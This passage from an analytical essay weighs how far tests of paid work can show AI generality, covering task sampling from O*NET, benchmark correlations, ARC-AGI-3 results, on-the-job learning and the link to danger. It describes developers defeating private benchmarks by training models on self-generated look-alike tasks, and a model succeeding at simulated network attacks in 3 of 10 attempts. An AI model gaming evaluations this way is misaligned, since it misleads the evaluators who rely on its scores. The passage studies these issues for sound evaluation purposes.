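These limits apply only to the population of tasks that the evaluator sampled. Mercor estimates that the tasks covered by existing benchmarks make up about a tenth of US working hours. A perfect record on a sample of those tasks would not show how well a system does the other nine-tenths. The limits also assume that graders catch all bad work. If they catch only half, the 1% limit becomes 2%.

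A system that fails 1% of tasks could also fail every task in some jobs. One per cent of O*NET's 18,838 task statements is 188, about as many as nine occupations contain. A sample of 300 tasks can cover at most 300 of the 923 occupations, and it has a 73% chance of including nothing from a particular occupation with 20 task statements. The sample is therefore much better evidence about the economy as a whole than about any one job.

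### Tasks that developers can prepare for

O*NET is public, so developers know in advance what kinds of work an evaluator might choose. A system could pass because its developer had prepared it for everything on the list, and still be useless at anything else. The breadth of each task statement partly answers this objection. Computing taxes is one line in the database, but an evaluator could invent any of millions of different households for the test, and the developer can't know which.

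Evaluators can also keep changing the kinds of task. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has proposed an annual event to test the most general AI systems available without telling developers the tasks beforehand. Surprise tasks would measure what the AI researcher François Chollet calls "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered before. Metaculus also wanted the event to rank systems by how general they were and to provide forecasting questions that could be settled within a year.

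A government could adopt most of this plan. At TheAgentCompany's price of nearly $6,000 per task, 300 new tasks a year would cost about $1.8 million, so the $7 million in the PREPARE Act would pay for almost four years of new tasks.

Secrecy helps less if the new tasks resemble the old ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how developers can defeat even a private test by having a model invent tasks like the published examples, solve them and check the answers. They then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat the process. After millions of tasks, almost every task in the private test will resemble one the model has practised. The foundation believes this happened to its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved one of the puzzles, it correctly matched numbers to the benchmark's colours, although the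 prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours.

A system trained so thoroughly that it could pass any task drawn from the whole economy would be able to do the economy's current work, and few employers would care how it had learned. It would be useful, but it might not be general, because it might fail when the work changed. An evaluator could check by scoring recently created kinds of work separately. If the system passed 98% of established tasks but only 60% of new ones that people found equally difficult, practice would probably explain much of its success.

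### Learning on the job

A new property manager spends months learning which boiler fails in cold weather and which tenants never report a leak. Tests that supply all the relevant facts or last only an afternoon don't measure this kind of learning. A hypothetical test that could measure it would have the manager and an AI system look after the same building for ten weeks, with an expert scoring their work.

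| | First week | Tenth week |
|---|---|---|
| Property manager | 60 | 90 |
| AI system | 80 | 81 |

A test in the first week would put the AI 20 points ahead, but by the tenth week it is 9 points behind.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider weak memory perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. Developers often compensate for this by giving a system a very long record of earlier work to read with each request. Hendrycks and colleagues call this approach a "capability contortion" because it uses a strength to hide a weakness, and they argue that it will not work for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience.

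The evidence from 2026 is more favourable to AI. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, the best score was 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026). Six months later, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has reached 100%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a much smaller system that scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard while running offline on a single graphics card. It learned each game only through its context and the files it wrote for itself. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices, which is a reason not to treat a high score as proof of one underlying ability.

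Astra's score depended heavily on memory. It scored 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, but at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The games are also short, designed for people to finish each one within about 20 minutes. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

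Learning over longer periods seems much weaker. In EBR-bench, a test from Epoch AI, AI systems play a long, campaign-style board game repeatedly. As of August 2026, they had shown little or no improvement. A national evaluation could test for this kind of learning by having a system work for one simulated employer over several weeks and checking whether its work improves.

### Work as people divide it

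O*NET's task statements describe work as people divide it, and they leave unstated the abilities that nearly every worker has, such as remembering yesterday's conversation or noticing one's own confusion. A system without these abilities might still pass every test if each task were tested separately.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that such missing abilities make people's intuitions about AI unreliable. In one of its examples, a model repeatedly failed at a chess problem even though it could have written a program to check whether its positions were valid. A person who could code that well would probably have noticed the failures and tried something else.

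The natural reply is that a system lacking an ability that matters at work should fail at some task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, DeepMind's successor to its levels framework, lists ten mental faculties and similarly predicts that a system with a significant weakness in any of them will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. A long record of success at whole jobs would therefore be good evidence that the system had the unlisted abilities or could manage without them. Success at short, separate tasks would be much weaker evidence. The paper recommends using both cognitive tests, to explain why a system fails, and realistic work, to predict its economic impact.

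### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single statistical factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

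Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to these correlations, not to the number of things someone can do. In people, one factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. AI models' scores are correlated too, so by that standard the models have had general intelligence for years, even though there were many jobs they could not do.

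Tests of paid work mostly follow the same pattern as other benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks, four of them economic (including GDPval), and found that the economic ones did not form a separate group. But when Zhu withheld one of the four and predicted its scores from the other eleven, a method using several factors explained about 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a simple average. This advantage disappeared with another family of statistical models. A composite index could therefore give a government most, but probably not all, of the information these tests provide about which AI model is ahead.

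The correlations do not prove that a single ability causes them. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and reading ability rise together because both increase with age. Newer AI models likewise tend to be better at everything, and Zhu found that the main factor closely tracked the models' release dates. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the data were also consistent with no reduction.

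Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, developers work on each skill separately and simply choose to improve them all. The evidence is mixed:

- Claude models were relatively good at tasks for agents and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits Anthropic's priorities at the time, and suggests that developers get the skills they pay for.
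- Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, although developers probably did not train them on it. This suggests that some ability does carry over.
- Krakauer found that the main factor's share of the variation fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived. But the two figures come from only eight and four models, so they are weak evidence that abilities are separating.

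Both explanations are probably partly right. The difference matters most to a forecaster for work that developers have neglected, such as a court clerk's. If the deep explanation is right, AI would get better at that work anyway, but if the contingent one is right, it might hardly improve until someone paid for the training data.

### Famous proofs and ordinary office work

AI's abilities are also very uneven. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous question about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. The same month, Epoch AI found that when the best models attempted its staff's tasks, their work always needed revision or was unusable.

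A model's skills can be uneven even when scores on different tests are highly correlated, because the correlation compares models with one another rather than one model's skills. For example, two tests could rank a group of models identically even though the newest model still fails most office tasks.

| Model released in | Mathematical proofs | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10% | 5% |
| 2025 | 50% | 20% |
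| 2026 | 95% | 45% |

The ARC Prize Foundation's explanation is that reasoning models do best where they have plenty of background knowledge and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. For example, a computer can check a formal proof but can't judge whether a newsletter is worth reading. The foundation adds that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge in this way. That contrast seems too strong, since people also reason better about subjects they know, but they can usually handle simple office work without having seen thousands of examples.

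People's abilities are uneven too. A brilliant mathematician may be bad at filling in expense claims, but she could learn in an afternoon, and her colleagues would know not to rely on her for that work. AI's weaknesses are harder to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still be difficult to use if people can't tell where it is reliable.

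On balance, the correlations are good evidence that new models improve across a broad range of tasks, but poor evidence that any of them is free of serious gaps. An evaluator assessing generality should report the occupations in which a system does worst, along with its average score. Hendrycks and colleagues give similar advice about their own score, because a system could get 90% overall and still be unable to form lasting memories.

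### Usefulness, general ability and danger

Passing tests of paid work is direct evidence that a system is economically useful and indirect evidence that it is generally able. The tests are a poor guide to whether it is dangerous, because a system could be dangerous without being good at ordinary jobs such as managing a block of flats. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that could create a pandemic pathogen and another that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or financial systems.

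A system can also be dangerous at a success rate that would make it useless to an employer. A version of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in only 3 of 10 attempts. Few firms would use a system that got 30% of their invoices right. But an attacker may need to succeed only once:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − success rate)^number of attempts

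An attacker with a 30% success rate has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The chance would be lower if the defenders noticed the early failures and responded. Attackers can also use AI for the tasks it does best and do the rest themselves, so a system's weaknesses protect the public less than one might expect from its average score.

Passing every work test wouldn't prove that a system was dangerous, because harm also depends on who can use the system, what safeguards it has and what it tends to do when nobody is checking. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* treats these tendencies as separate from ability and recommends testing them too. But a system that could do the work of every microbiologist and security engineer would have some dangerous abilities, and a government should investigate them even if the system can't yet do office work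 well.

A random sample of economic tasks would be a bad way to look for dangerous abilities. It would probably include no microbiology, especially if the evaluator weighted occupations by employment. Safety testers need to choose the few tasks that could cause the most harm and test those thoroughly. They also can't treat a low score before release as a limit on what a system will ever do because, as Epoch AI points out, an AI that improves through repeated attempts could become better at dangerous tasks after testing ends.
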